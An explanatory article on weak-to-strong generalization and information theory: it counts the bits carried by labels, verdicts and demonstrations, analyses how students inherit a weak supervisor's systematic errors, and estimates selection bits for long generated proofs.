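# How much information supervision carries: class labels and long generated outputs

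## Weak supervisors, strong students and how information is counted

Supervision in machine learning means the answers, judgments and examples from which a model learns a task. How much of the task it specifies varies widely. When a supervisor labels a film review "positive", choosing between two words, that label is the entire correct output. Now suppose the supervisor is training a model to write mathematical proofs 2,000 tokens long. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Marking a finished proof "correct" is also a choice between two words, but it doesn't supply the 2,000 tokens of the proof, which must come from another source.

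A model's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to rules and outputs before the supervisor's signal arrives. These probabilities come mostly from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe this stage as self-supervised, because the training signal comes from the text itself, for instance from words the model has to predict, and not from human annotators. A supervisor usually comes in during fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows and adapts the model to particular tasks. By then the model already assigns far higher probability to some rules and outputs than to others.

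The prior matters most when the supervisor is less capable than the model it trains. Such a supervisor, whether a person or a model, is called weak, and the pre-trained model that learns from it is called the strong student.

### The experiment of 2023

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the current experimental approach to this problem in the OpenAI study *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They worried that a future assistant could write a million lines of complicated code that no human could reliably check for safety or for faithfulness to the instructions. Nobody could test that case directly, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

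The design has three steps. The researchers first fine-tuned a small pre-trained model on true labels, and this model became the weak supervisor. It then labelled examples that it had not trained on, and a much larger model, the strong student, trained on those labels, mistakes included. Finally they fine-tuned the same large model on true labels, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. The result of an experiment is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

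performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that merely copied its supervisor would recover none of it, and Burns and colleagues expected that outcome from plain training on unlimited weak labels. They hoped for better because training can elicit an ability the student already has instead of teaching it a new one. For elicitation, the labels need only indicate which of the student's abilities to use.

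The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pre-training compute. On language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Results on chess puzzles ranged from close to zero with the smallest supervisors to above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, students usually recovered only about 10%. On the language tasks, adding a term to the training objective that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they disagreed with the label, raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between supervisor and student.

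We can learn little from these figures about proofs or programs, because almost nothing in the experiment required a long answer. The language tasks were 22 classification datasets, on topics including ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, and the researchers converted them all to two classes. A multiple-choice question became several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer and a label of right or wrong. They also replaced the model's output layer, which normally produces words, with one that had two outputs. Each item in the ChatGPT data also had a two-way label, which marked the preferred of two possible replies to a conversation. Only the chess puzzles required the student to generate anything, and there the answer was a single move, even in puzzles whose full solution runs to several. In a position with 32 legal moves, naming one of them takes five binary choices.

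Burns and colleagues left "complicated generative tasks" to future work, and some of the theory that followed also covered only short answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds for classification and regression (predicting a number), and attributes the main limits to the weak model and the training objective.

On the language tasks, the weak labels were "soft", meaning they gave the student the supervisor's probability for each class, such as 0.83 for "positive", instead of a yes or no. This complicates any count of bits, because the one-bit maximum for a yes-or-no label applies only to hard labels. A probability rounded to two decimals can take 101 values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits.

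### Labels, verdicts and demonstrations

A label is the answer a supervisor picks for an input from a short fixed list, such as yes or no. The list can also be longer, as in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for training image classifiers, which has 1,000 categories. In both cases, the supervisor can write out every permissible answer in advance, and the student chooses among them.

A verdict is the supervisor's pass-or-fail judgment of an output the student has written. It looks like a yes-or-no label, but it applies to the student's own work, so the information it carries depends on what the student can produce. If every attempt fails, the student learns that those attempts were wrong but never sees a correct one.

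The third form is the demonstration, a full output that the supervisor writes for the student to imitate. It specifies every token, but it requires a supervisor who can do the task, and a weak supervisor may not be able to.

For a mathematical conjecture, the label might be "true", the verdict on the student's attempted proof might be "fail", and the demonstration would be a proof. Practical training often mixes these forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for turning a language model into an assistant, people label pairs of replies by which one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences and then scores the assistant's new replies. These scores are close to verdicts, but with a number instead of pass or fail. Burns and colleagues studied only the training of the reward model, not the reinforcement learning that follows.

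### Surprisal, entropy and mutual information

The bit, the unit for comparing these forms of supervision, comes from Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which founded information theory. The paper treats a message as a selection from a set of possible messages and measures its information by a logarithm, which gives bits when the base is 2. A relay with two stable positions stores one bit, and a teletype with 32 symbols sends five bits per symbol. The theory deliberately ignores meaning, which Shannon called "irrelevant to the engineering problem".

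Surprisal is the information gained from seeing a particular event happen. For an event of probability p it is −log₂ p, so an event with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The usual training loss for a language model is the surprisal of the correct token under the model's predictions.

Surprisal therefore depends on the reader. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives figures for a single token of text. Specifying one takes about 16 bits for a reader who knows nothing about token frequencies, about 11 bits for a reader who knows how common each token is, and only a few bits for a well-trained model that has read the preceding text. The same 2,000-token proof thus takes 32,000 bits, 22,000 bits or, at three bits per token, 6,000 bits to specify. Even the lowest figure is the number of bits needed to specify one particular proof. Since many different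 proofs of a theorem may be acceptable, specifying any correct one can take far fewer bits.

Entropy is average surprisal. For a yes-or-no event of probability p,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

If half of all reviews are positive, a label has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. If 90% are positive, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because guessing "positive" every time would be right for most reviews.

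Mutual information is the average number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. It equals the entropy of the quantity of interest minus the average entropy that remains after the observation. Suppose that reviews divide evenly between two classes and a supervisor labels 90% of each class correctly. The true class has 1 bit of entropy beforehand and 0.47 bits once the supervisor's label is known, so the label carries 0.53 bits about the truth. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the signal, so singling out one rule among a million equally probable ones takes at least about 20 yes-or-no labels on average. If the student's prior has already narrowed the rules to four equally probable ones, it needs two labels.

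The one-bit limit on a binary label applies to the average over possible answers, and a single answer can provide more. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, appear to deny the limit when they call it a common confusion to believe that a binary label provides at most one bit. They describe a learner who weighs m equally probable rules and sees an example that only one of them fits, which reduces uncertainty about the rule from log₂ m bits to zero. Suppose there are 1,024 equally probable rules, and exactly one predicts "yes" for a certain input. A "yes" has a surprisal of 10 bits and identifies the rule. But the learner should expect "no", which eliminates only one rule, and the average over the two answers is about 0.011 bits. A supervisor who knows the right rule can choose that input on purpose, but the choice itself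 then carries information.

The formal proposition in the same paper is narrower than the example because it also requires each possible label to correspond to the same number of rules. Both conditions can hold only when there are as many rules as labels. A yes-or-no label then distinguishes between two rules and carries one bit, which matches the ordinary count.

### Three meanings of "bits of supervision"

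Yann LeCun's cake analogy popularized comparing kinds of training by their bits. LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, told a conference in 2016 that if intelligence is a cake, unsupervised learning is the bulk of it, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) reports that he later replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised", and puts the contribution of self-supervised learning at millions of bits per sample. LeCun explained the arithmetic in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun* episode. In reinforcement learning, the machine receives a single number once in a while. An ImageNet label picks one of 1,000 classes, so it supplies a little less than 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 is 9.97). A machine that predicts how a video continues then receives the entire clip.

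Reinforcement learning researchers answered with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. One of them, Pieter Abbeel, pointed to Hindsight Experience Replay, a method that treats whatever a trial achieved as if it had been the goal, so failed trials also yield a useful signal.

LeCun's figures measure the size of the signal. That is a legitimate thing to measure, but much of a video clip is the exact movement of leaves and shadows, which few tasks call for. The phrase "bits of supervision" can refer to three different quantities:

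- **The entropy of the signal** is how unpredictable the supervisor's message is to the student, whatever the message concerns.
- **The information about the target** is the mutual information between the message and the thing the student is meant to find, which may be a general rule or one correct output.
- **The supervisor's knowledge** is everything the supervisor had to know or work out in order to send that message.

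They come apart even in simple cases.

| Signal | Entropy of the signal | Information about the target | What the supervisor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label decided by a coin toss | 1 bit | None | A coin |
| Label on a film review, 90% reliable, classes balanced | 1 bit | 0.53 bits about the true class | Ability to read the review |
| Verdict on a 2,000-token proof, when half of all attempts pass | 1 bit | At most 1 bit | Ability to check the whole argument |
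| Demonstration of a 2,000-token proof | About 6,000 bits, at 3 bits per token | Less, because choices of wording count towards the 6,000 | A proof, found or copied |

Donoway and colleagues analyse the coin-toss case in general form. When labels are random, each takes the same number of bits to encode however long training lasts. The model may memorise the labels it has seen, but its loss on new examples does not improve, and their measure of generalizable learning is zero on average. A thousand coin-toss labels therefore provide no supervision, even though they contain a thousand bits of signal.

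A message can never carry more information about the target than its own entropy, or more than the supervisor has. It can carry any smaller amount. For example, an expert who has studied a proof for a month may pass on only one bit of what they learned.

The supervisor's knowledge is also the hardest of the three to express in bits. Whether a particular 300-digit number is prime follows from the definition of a prime, so a reasoner with unlimited time would have no uncertainty about it, and Shannon's measure would give zero. A real supervisor has to do the computation. Charles Bennett's notion of logical depth takes computation into account. *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) explains an object's depth as the computation time needed to produce it from a description of nearly minimal size. For example, a program of a few lines can list whether each of the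 first billion whole numbers is prime. The list therefore contains very little information, as measured by its shortest description, but producing it takes billions of machine steps. A single verdict is too short for the measure to apply, since "print yes" describes it completely. A long message may also reflect very little knowledge, since a supervisor who copies a proof out of a textbook sends thousands of bits without being able to check a line.

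## What a weak supervisor's yes-or-no labels tell the student

A student that receives k yes-or-no labels sees one of 2^k possible sequences of answers. If the training procedure and inputs are fixed, each sequence leads to one final rule, so k labels can distinguish at most 2^k rules. Ten labels, for example, can distinguish at most 1,024.

Whether that is enough depends on the student's prior. If a student has no expectations about film reviews, every way of marking 1,000 reviews as positive or negative is equally probable to it. It needs all 1,000 labels to learn the marks, and afterwards it still can't predict the mark of review 1,001. A pre-trained student starts with far fewer plausible rules. Donoway and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" may all be correct responses, depending on the task. A student that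 can already do all three tasks only has to find out which one the supervisor is labelling for. That takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so two well-chosen yes-or-no labels are enough.

In practice the student may need more labels than this count, because a label helps only where the remaining rules disagree. Suppose two rules are left, "the review is positive" and "the review recommends the film", and they give the same answer for 95% of reviews. Labels on those reviews carry no information about which rule is right. If the supervisor labels reviews at random, the student needs 20 labels on average to get one that separates the two rules.

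### Random errors

In the simplest case, a weak supervisor answers correctly with probability a on every input, and its errors are independent of the input and of each other. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, each label carries 1 − H(a) bits about the truth. When a is 90%, this is the 0.53 bits from the earlier example.

Suppose the student must identify the correct rule among 1,000 equally probable ones, which takes log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. If the supervisor's labels are 75% accurate, each carries 0.189 bits, so the student needs at least 53 labels (9.97 ÷ 0.189 = 52.8).

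| Supervisor's accuracy | Bits per label | Minimum number of labels to identify one rule in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | 344 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 53 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 11 |
| 100% | 1 | 10 |

When the supervisor's accuracy is near 50%, the information per label shrinks with the square of its advantage over guessing. A supervisor with 55% accuracy supplies about 0.007 bits per label, a quarter of what one with 60% accuracy supplies.

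Computer scientists have studied the same problem as noisy binary search, in which a searcher asks questions to find one of n items and some of the answers are wrong. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) treats the search as sending log₂ n bits through an unreliable channel. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that the number of questions any algorithm needs is about log n divided by the information in one noisy answer, or slightly fewer if the algorithm may sometimes fail. The bounds in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023) have a second term, which grows as the allowed chance of failure shrinks.

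A student that can't choose its inputs will probably need well over 53 labels. Suppose that each wrong rule agrees with the right one on a random half of all inputs. The right rule then matches about 75% of the labels and any particular wrong rule about 50%, but one of the 999 wrong rules may do better by luck. The chance that a particular wrong rule matches at least as many of n labels as the right one is at most 0.933^n, by the Chernoff bound. With 143 labels, the chance that any of the 999 does so is below 5%. A student that picks the rule matching the most labels therefore has a better than 95% chance of finding the right one and answering every question correctly, even though about a quarter of its labels were wrong. Random errors increase the number of labels the student needs, but they don't limit how good it can become.

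The same count helps explain a negative result. Burns and colleagues tried training students only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. At 60%, a tenth of the labels carries about as much information as the full set if that tenth is 80% accurate, because each of its labels then carries 0.28 bits. At 75%, no tenth can match the full set, which carries 0.19 bits per label. Even if every label in the tenth were right, each would carry only 1 bit, which is 0.1 bits when averaged over the full set.

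### One surprising label

A single "yes" can identify one rule among 1,024 without breaking the one-bit limit, because such an answer is rare. Donoway and colleagues attach a more general statement to their proposition, and it agrees with the limit. Under that statement, one example can add at most the smaller of log |Y| and log m to their measure of generalizable learning, where |Y| is the number of possible labels and m is the number of rules.

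The example also assumes that the supervisor never errs. Suppose the supervisor is right 90% of the time, and it answers "yes" where only one of the 1,024 rules predicts "yes". It is over 100 times as probable that one of the other 1,023 rules is right and the supervisor has made a mistake as that the label and the surprising rule are both right. The probability of the surprising rule rises from 0.1% to only 0.9%, and the average information in such a label falls from 0.011 bits to 0.0025. A student with a weak supervisor should therefore treat one very surprising label as a probable error, and wait for others that support it.

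### Systematic errors

More labels remove the effect of errors only if the errors don't follow a pattern that the student can learn. Suppose a supervisor labels every review correctly except the long ones, which make up 10% of each class and which it always gets wrong. Each label still carries 0.53 bits about the class of its own review, as if the errors were random. But together the labels perfectly fit a different rule, which is to give the correct label unless the review is long, and then give the opposite one. With enough labels, the student can learn that rule with certainty and still be only 90% accurate. The number of bits per label therefore can't be used to tell whether the errors are random or follow a pattern.

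Burns and colleagues compared random and systematic errors by training linear classifiers on features that a mid-sized model had computed for SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce every mistake the supervisor made. After training on about 13,000 of the supervisor's labels, the student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers then randomly flipped some of the true labels until they had the same error rate as the supervisor's labels. A student trained on these became far more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student nearly matched the accuracy of that supervisor's original labels, so it had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

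In an extreme version, the researchers made it trivial to copy the supervisor by adding its opinion to every question, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Plain training then recovered 0.2% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, down from around 20% on the original tasks. Training with the added confidence term recovered about 5%, down from around 80%.

### When copying becomes the shorter explanation

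A two-part code gives a rough estimate of when a student will switch from the true rule to the supervisor's. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) sets out the method. A sender and a receiver both have the inputs, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a rule and then uses it to encode the labels, choosing the rule that makes the total message shortest. A rule with prior probability P takes −log₂ P bits to describe, so rules that are more probable under the student's prior have shorter descriptions.

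Suppose that a share e of the labels is consistently wrong and that the supervisor's rule is D bits longer than the true rule, whose length is L. For n labels, the sender has two options:

true rule plus a list of exceptions: L + n × H(e) bits

supervisor's rule, with no exceptions: L + D bits

If 10% of the labels are wrong, each exception takes 3.32 bits to encode and each regular label takes 0.15 bits, for an average of 0.47 bits per label. At first, the true rule plus its list of exceptions is shorter than the supervisor's rule. But the list grows with every label while D stays fixed, so the supervisor's rule becomes the shorter description once n exceeds D ÷ H(e). If D is 5,000 bits, the switch comes at 5,000 ÷ 0.469, or about 10,700 labels. For the same D, it would come after about 62,000 labels if 1% were wrong and about 6,200 if 25% were wrong.

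Random errors don't lead to such a switch, because no compact rule predicts them. A description of the supervisor's behaviour must also list the errors, so D grows as fast as that list.

The student may also adopt some of the supervisor's mistakes before others. Suppose that half of the mistakes follow a simple pattern that takes 50 bits to describe, and the other half follow a complicated one that takes 4,950. Adding the simple pattern to the true rule reduces the bits needed to record exceptions from 0.47 to 0.29 per label, so it shortens the total description after about 270 labels. Adding the complicated pattern as well shortens it only after about 17,300. Burns and colleagues observed something similar when they flipped the labels of the longest inputs in a dataset, which is a very simple pattern. Their students began to copy these errors much faster than the errors of a real weak model.

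The derivation is an idealisation. A neural network has no obvious description length. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* notes that one must first round the parameters to some precision, and that the precision chosen changes the balance between the two parts of the code. Gradient descent also doesn't search through rules in order of length.

Even an ideal learner of this kind has weaknesses when it can choose among all possible rules instead of two. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) builds on a 2004 result by Grünwald and Langford, who showed that in the worst case the standard two-part code doesn't converge on the best available rule even with unlimited data. This suggests that the code penalizes long rules too little. *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (Manoj and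 Srebro, 2023) studies a learner that picks the shortest program reproducing every label, including random errors. It performs worse than a learner that balances length against fit, but better than guessing. A student that fits every label therefore loses accuracy even when the errors are random.

The training results of Burns and colleagues fit the general prediction. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT, when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the training set. No label had been repeated by then, so the student was learning to predict the supervisor rather than memorizing individual examples. The final students also agreed with their supervisors too often. A student that always gives the true answer agrees with a 90% accurate supervisor on 90% of inputs,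 but the students' agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

Stopping training at the best moment raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on the ChatGPT comparisons and by 15 on the language tasks. Finding that moment required the true labels, so this isn't a usable method. When the researchers used weak labels to choose the stopping point, the language-task result was 10 points below the best. The confidence term made the choice of labels matter less. When the gap between the models was wide, choosing the stopping point with true labels instead of weak ones added only about 5 points with the confidence term, compared with 15 for plain training.

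The two-part code doesn't explain everything in these experiments. When supervisor and student were close in size, accuracy typically kept rising to the end of training. A weaker supervisor makes more mistakes, which should make the switch happen earlier, but a much stronger student may also need more bits to describe those mistakes, which should delay it. The formula doesn't predict which effect is larger. In addition, the labels on the language tasks were probabilities, which carry more information about the supervisor's rule than hard yes-or-no labels, so copying could start earlier than a count for hard labels suggests.

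Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to do so. A small language model's errors may be unnatural for a large one and need a long code. This may not hold for human errors. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour well, which would make D small and the switch early.

### Why disagreement can measure the gain

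Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result for students that can't copy everything. It concerns regression, where the model predicts a number and its error is the average squared difference from the truth:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

Disagreement, or "misfit", is the average squared difference between the student's and supervisor's predictions. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the trained student's disagreement with it is 4, the student's error is at most 1. Disagreement can be measured without true labels, so the theorem offers a way to estimate an improvement that the supervisor can't check.

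The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The loss is squared error.
- The set of functions available to the student is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two available functions is also available. This holds when fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer and leaves the rest of the model frozen.
- The true function is in that set, a condition called realizability.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor over the whole distribution of inputs.

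The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Write w for the supervisor's function, s for the student's and t for the true one, and let E stand for the average over inputs. Since w − t = (w − s) + (s − t), squaring and averaging gives

E(w − t)² = E(w − s)² + E(s − t)² + 2E[(w − s)(s − t)].

The left side is the supervisor's error, and the first two terms on the right are the disagreement and the student's error. We still need to show that the last term isn't negative. By convexity, every point on the line from s to t is available to the student. If the last term were negative, a small step from s towards t would bring the student closer to w. But s is already the available function closest to w, so the last term can't be negative.

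The student improves because it can't represent part of the supervisor's error. Suppose the error has two independent components, one of size 1 that the student can represent and one of size 2 that it can't. The supervisor's squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. The student inherits only the first component, so its squared error is 1 and its squared disagreement with the supervisor is 4. If it could represent both, it would copy the supervisor exactly and gain nothing. The theorem is consistent with the two-part code because a restricted student never switches to the part of the supervisor's rule that it can't represent, however many labels it sees. Full fine-tuning of a large model removes much of this protection.

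Charikar and colleagues relax the last two assumptions, which adds error terms. One of these shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. In their synthetic experiments, gain and disagreement were almost equal. They also predicted properties of molecules with a pre-trained model supervised by eight smaller ones, and chose among the resulting students using the supervisor's error minus the disagreement. On a dataset of lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat), this picked the best student, but that student's true error was 1.07, above the inequality's limit of 0.90 if the assumptions held exactly. On another dataset, the formula again picked the best student but gave negative values, which are impossible for a squared error. On a third, it picked a student with an error of 5.0 when the best had 3.8.

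### From squared error to yes-or-no labels

Yes-or-no labels need a different loss, such as cross-entropy, which is the average surprisal of the true label. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. The disagreement between student and supervisor is then a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one set of probabilities is from another. If this divergence is 0.1 bits per input, the student's average surprisal at the true labels is at least 0.1 bits lower than the supervisor's.

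To get this guarantee, Mulgund and Pabbaraju had to change the training in two ways. An ordinary classification layer doesn't give a convex set of functions, so they trained a weighted average of k such layers, which adds an error term that shrinks as 1/√k. They also reversed the usual objective, averaging the mismatch using the student's probabilities instead of the supervisor's.

The researchers tested the method with 100 layers on four text datasets, with the smallest GPT-2 model supervising three larger ones. Larger students disagreed more with the supervisor and had lower loss, as the theory suggests. But the gain was consistently smaller than the disagreement, so it fell short of the guaranteed minimum. The researchers attribute much of this shortfall to the realizability assumption not holding, since even students trained on true labels had considerable loss. When they measured error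 against the best strong model instead of the truth, gain and disagreement matched much better. Someone who treats disagreement as a guaranteed gain may therefore overestimate the gain. The guarantee also applies only to loss, although accuracy tended to improve too.

Increasing disagreement isn't useful in itself, since a student that answers at random disagrees with its supervisor often and learns nothing. For classification, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. A large gain therefore requires some disagreement, which also allows an equally large loss. Training on weak labels reduces disagreement, so the objective itself works against a large gain.

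In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) later proved a theorem that shows more precisely which errors disappear. It assumes neither convexity nor realizability, because it averages over the randomness in training the two models. Its inequality has an explicit error term, which vanishes under squared loss when the student's prediction equals the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have led to that student. Such a student loses the errors that vary among those supervisors but keeps the errors they share. In an example with linear models, Xu and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large student comes arbitrarily close to this average. Their analysis also gives a reason to prefer students with confident predictions, which is consistent with the success of the confidence term on language tasks.

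### Choosing a supervisor

If students inherit only part of a supervisor's error, the most accurate supervisor isn't necessarily the best teacher. If the two error components in the example swapped sizes, the student could represent the component of size 2 but not the one of size 1. The supervisor's error would still be 5, but the student's would be 4 instead of 1.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, develop this point for several weak supervisors. They consider squared loss, a student that learns linearly from its labels, and training that finds the closest available function. The student's error then consists of the part of the truth it can't represent and the part of the supervisor's error it can. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other, so the second student is worse than its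 supervisors.

Weak labels alone can't always show whether training on them helps. Li and Cai construct two supervisors and two possible truths, with the same inputs, weak labels and trained students under both truths. Training on the first supervisor's labels raises the error by 1 under one truth and lowers it by 3 under the other, compared with using the supervisor directly. For the second supervisor, the results are reversed. Even unlimited weak labels therefore carry zero bits about which truth holds, so any procedure that relies on them alone will be wrong about whether training helps at least half the time under at least one of the two truths.

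A modest number of correct labels can be enough to judge reliably whether training would help. In simulations, Li and Cai needed 100 to 110 when the comparisons between supervisors all depended on the same missing information, even as the number of comparisons grew from 2 to 256. When each comparison depended on different information, the number of labels needed rose from 175 to 749. These correct labels are used to identify the errors the student would inherit from the weak labels, not to teach it the task.

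All of these experiments used synthetic data, and the theory doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network. In one constructed set of supervisors, the rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai leave open how often real supervisors behave like this. Burns and colleagues provide some evidence from language models. They made several equally accurate sets of labels by flipping labels at random, on the longest or shortest inputs, or on the inputs where a model trained on true labels was most or least confident. The share of the gap that students recovered varied widely between these sets.

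## How many bits it takes to pick out a correct long output

A 2,000-token proof takes about 33,000, 6,000 or 10 bits to specify, depending on what the student can contribute and whether the supervisor wants one particular proof or would accept any correct one.

Without a student, the supervisor has to pick out the proof from all texts of the same length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token takes log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so the whole 2,000-token text takes about 33,200 bits.

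Picking out a correct long output takes fewer bits if supervisor and student share a trained language model. The model predicts each token from those before it, and arithmetic coding uses the model's probabilities to encode the text in about as many bits as its surprisal. Toby Ord's estimate for Oxford Martin AIGI is roughly 3 bits per token, so one particular proof takes about 6,000 bits. In 2026, researchers measured a similar average, 2.7 bits per token, when they used Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, to compress chatbot conversations. Fine-tuning the model on conversations about the same topic lowered the average to 1.4.

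Now suppose that any correct proof will do, and that one in a thousand of the student's own attempts is correct. The supervisor can let the student write a long list of attempts and send only the position of a correct one. That takes about 10 bits, since log₂ 1,000 is 9.97. This quantity is the number of selection bits. If p is the pass rate, meaning the probability that one output sampled from the student is correct, then

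selection bits = −log₂ p.

The formula also measures how far the student's probabilities must move for the student to always succeed. Suppose we discard every incorrect proof and keep the relative probabilities of the correct ones. Each correct proof becomes 1/p times as probable as before, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is exactly −log₂ p. This is the smallest divergence possible for any set of probabilities that guarantees a correct proof. Sending the position of the first correct attempt in a list takes slightly more than −log₂ p bits. With a pass rate of one in a thousand, it takes 11.4 bits on average, compared with about 10.0 from the formula.

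### Why it matters that many proofs are correct

If a proof has 100 places where either of two phrasings would be fine, it has 2^100 equally good versions. Specifying one of them takes 100 more bits than accepting whichever one the student writes.

The same reasoning explains the difference between 6,000 bits and 10. If the student gives each correct proof a probability of 2^−6,000, but one attempt in a thousand succeeds, there must be about 2^5,990 correct proofs. They differ in wording, variable names, the order of the lemmas and sometimes the main idea. Almost all of the 6,000 bits therefore specify choices that don't affect correctness. Real proofs aren't equally probable, but the pass rate is still the sum of their probabilities, so many very improbable proofs can add up to a reasonable chance of success.

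The researchers who compressed the conversations also found that much of a typical solution can be cut. They asked Opus, a large model in Anthropic's Claude family, to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, which roughly halved the compressed size. As a check, they hid the final answer before the rewrite and had the model work it out again from the short version.

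Some tasks, such as quoting a law word for word, have only one correct output. The pass rate is then the probability of that text, and the selection bits equal its surprisal.

### The student's share of the bits

Whatever the supervisor doesn't have to specify comes from the student's prior:

bits from the prior = bits needed without the student − selection bits

Both terms on the right must refer to the same target. Subtracting 10 from 33,200 would credit the student with choosing a particular wording, which the task doesn't require. If 2^5,990 of the 2^33,219 texts of 2,000 tokens are correct proofs, a random text is correct with probability 2^−27,229, so finding any correct proof without the student takes 27,229 bits. The student's prior supplies 27,219 of them, and the supervisor must supply the other 10.

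Nobody can count the correct proofs of a real theorem, so the figure of 27,229 is only an illustration. The selection bits are easier to estimate, because that requires only samples from the student and a way to check whether each one is correct.

The prior's contribution can also be interpreted in terms of search time. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) considers tasks with a checker that recognises correct solutions. An untrained solver could try every possible text until one passed. Training data then supply no information by Shannon's measure, since the task already determines which solutions are correct, just as a theorem determines which texts prove it. But the search time grows exponentially with the length of the solution.

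Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the largest factor by which training can speed up the search equals the algorithmic mutual information between the training data and the solution. This is the number of bits that access to the data removes from the shortest program that produces the solution. Each shared bit can halve the search time. In the proof example, the student's 27,219 bits reduce the expected number of attempts by a factor of 2^27,219. The theorem describes the best solver anyone could train on the data, so an actual model may do much worse.

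### Weaker students and harder tasks

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a predecessor of selection bits. The number of bits is log₂(1/p), where p is the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. A one-in-a-million solution therefore counts as 19.9 bits. A later post, *How to measure optimisation power*, cites this example and objects that "a million random tries" is unclear, because the tries could come from many different distributions.

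Selection bits avoid this problem because the student generates the tries, but the number of bits then depends on the student. The same proof can take 1 selection bit for one student and 30 for another. Yudkowsky noticed a similar effect in people, who give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard. The number of bits also changes with the prompt and the sampling settings, since a hint can raise the pass rate without any training.

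| Pass rate | Selection bits | Bits from the prior | Tokens written per correct proof, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 27,228 | 4,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 27,219 | 2 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 20 | 27,209 | 2 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 30 | 27,199 | 2 trillion |
| Random text, no student | 27,229 | 0 | Beyond any computer |

Even with a pass rate of one in a billion, the prior supplies 99.9% of the bits. That percentage is misleading because every bit the student fails to supply doubles the expected number of attempts. Going from 10 selection bits to 30 lowers the prior's share by less than 0.1 percentage points but makes a correct proof a million times rarer. The number of selection bits rises when the theorem is harder or the student is weaker.

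Small differences in per-step reliability can cause large differences in pass rate. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the student gets each one right with probability 0.7, independently. The pass rate is 0.7^20, or about one in 1,250, which corresponds to 10.3 selection bits. A stronger student with 90% reliability per step needs about 3 bits, while a weaker one with 50% needs 20. In this model the selection bits grow with the number of steps that can go wrong, so extra tokens that carry no risk of error don't add any.

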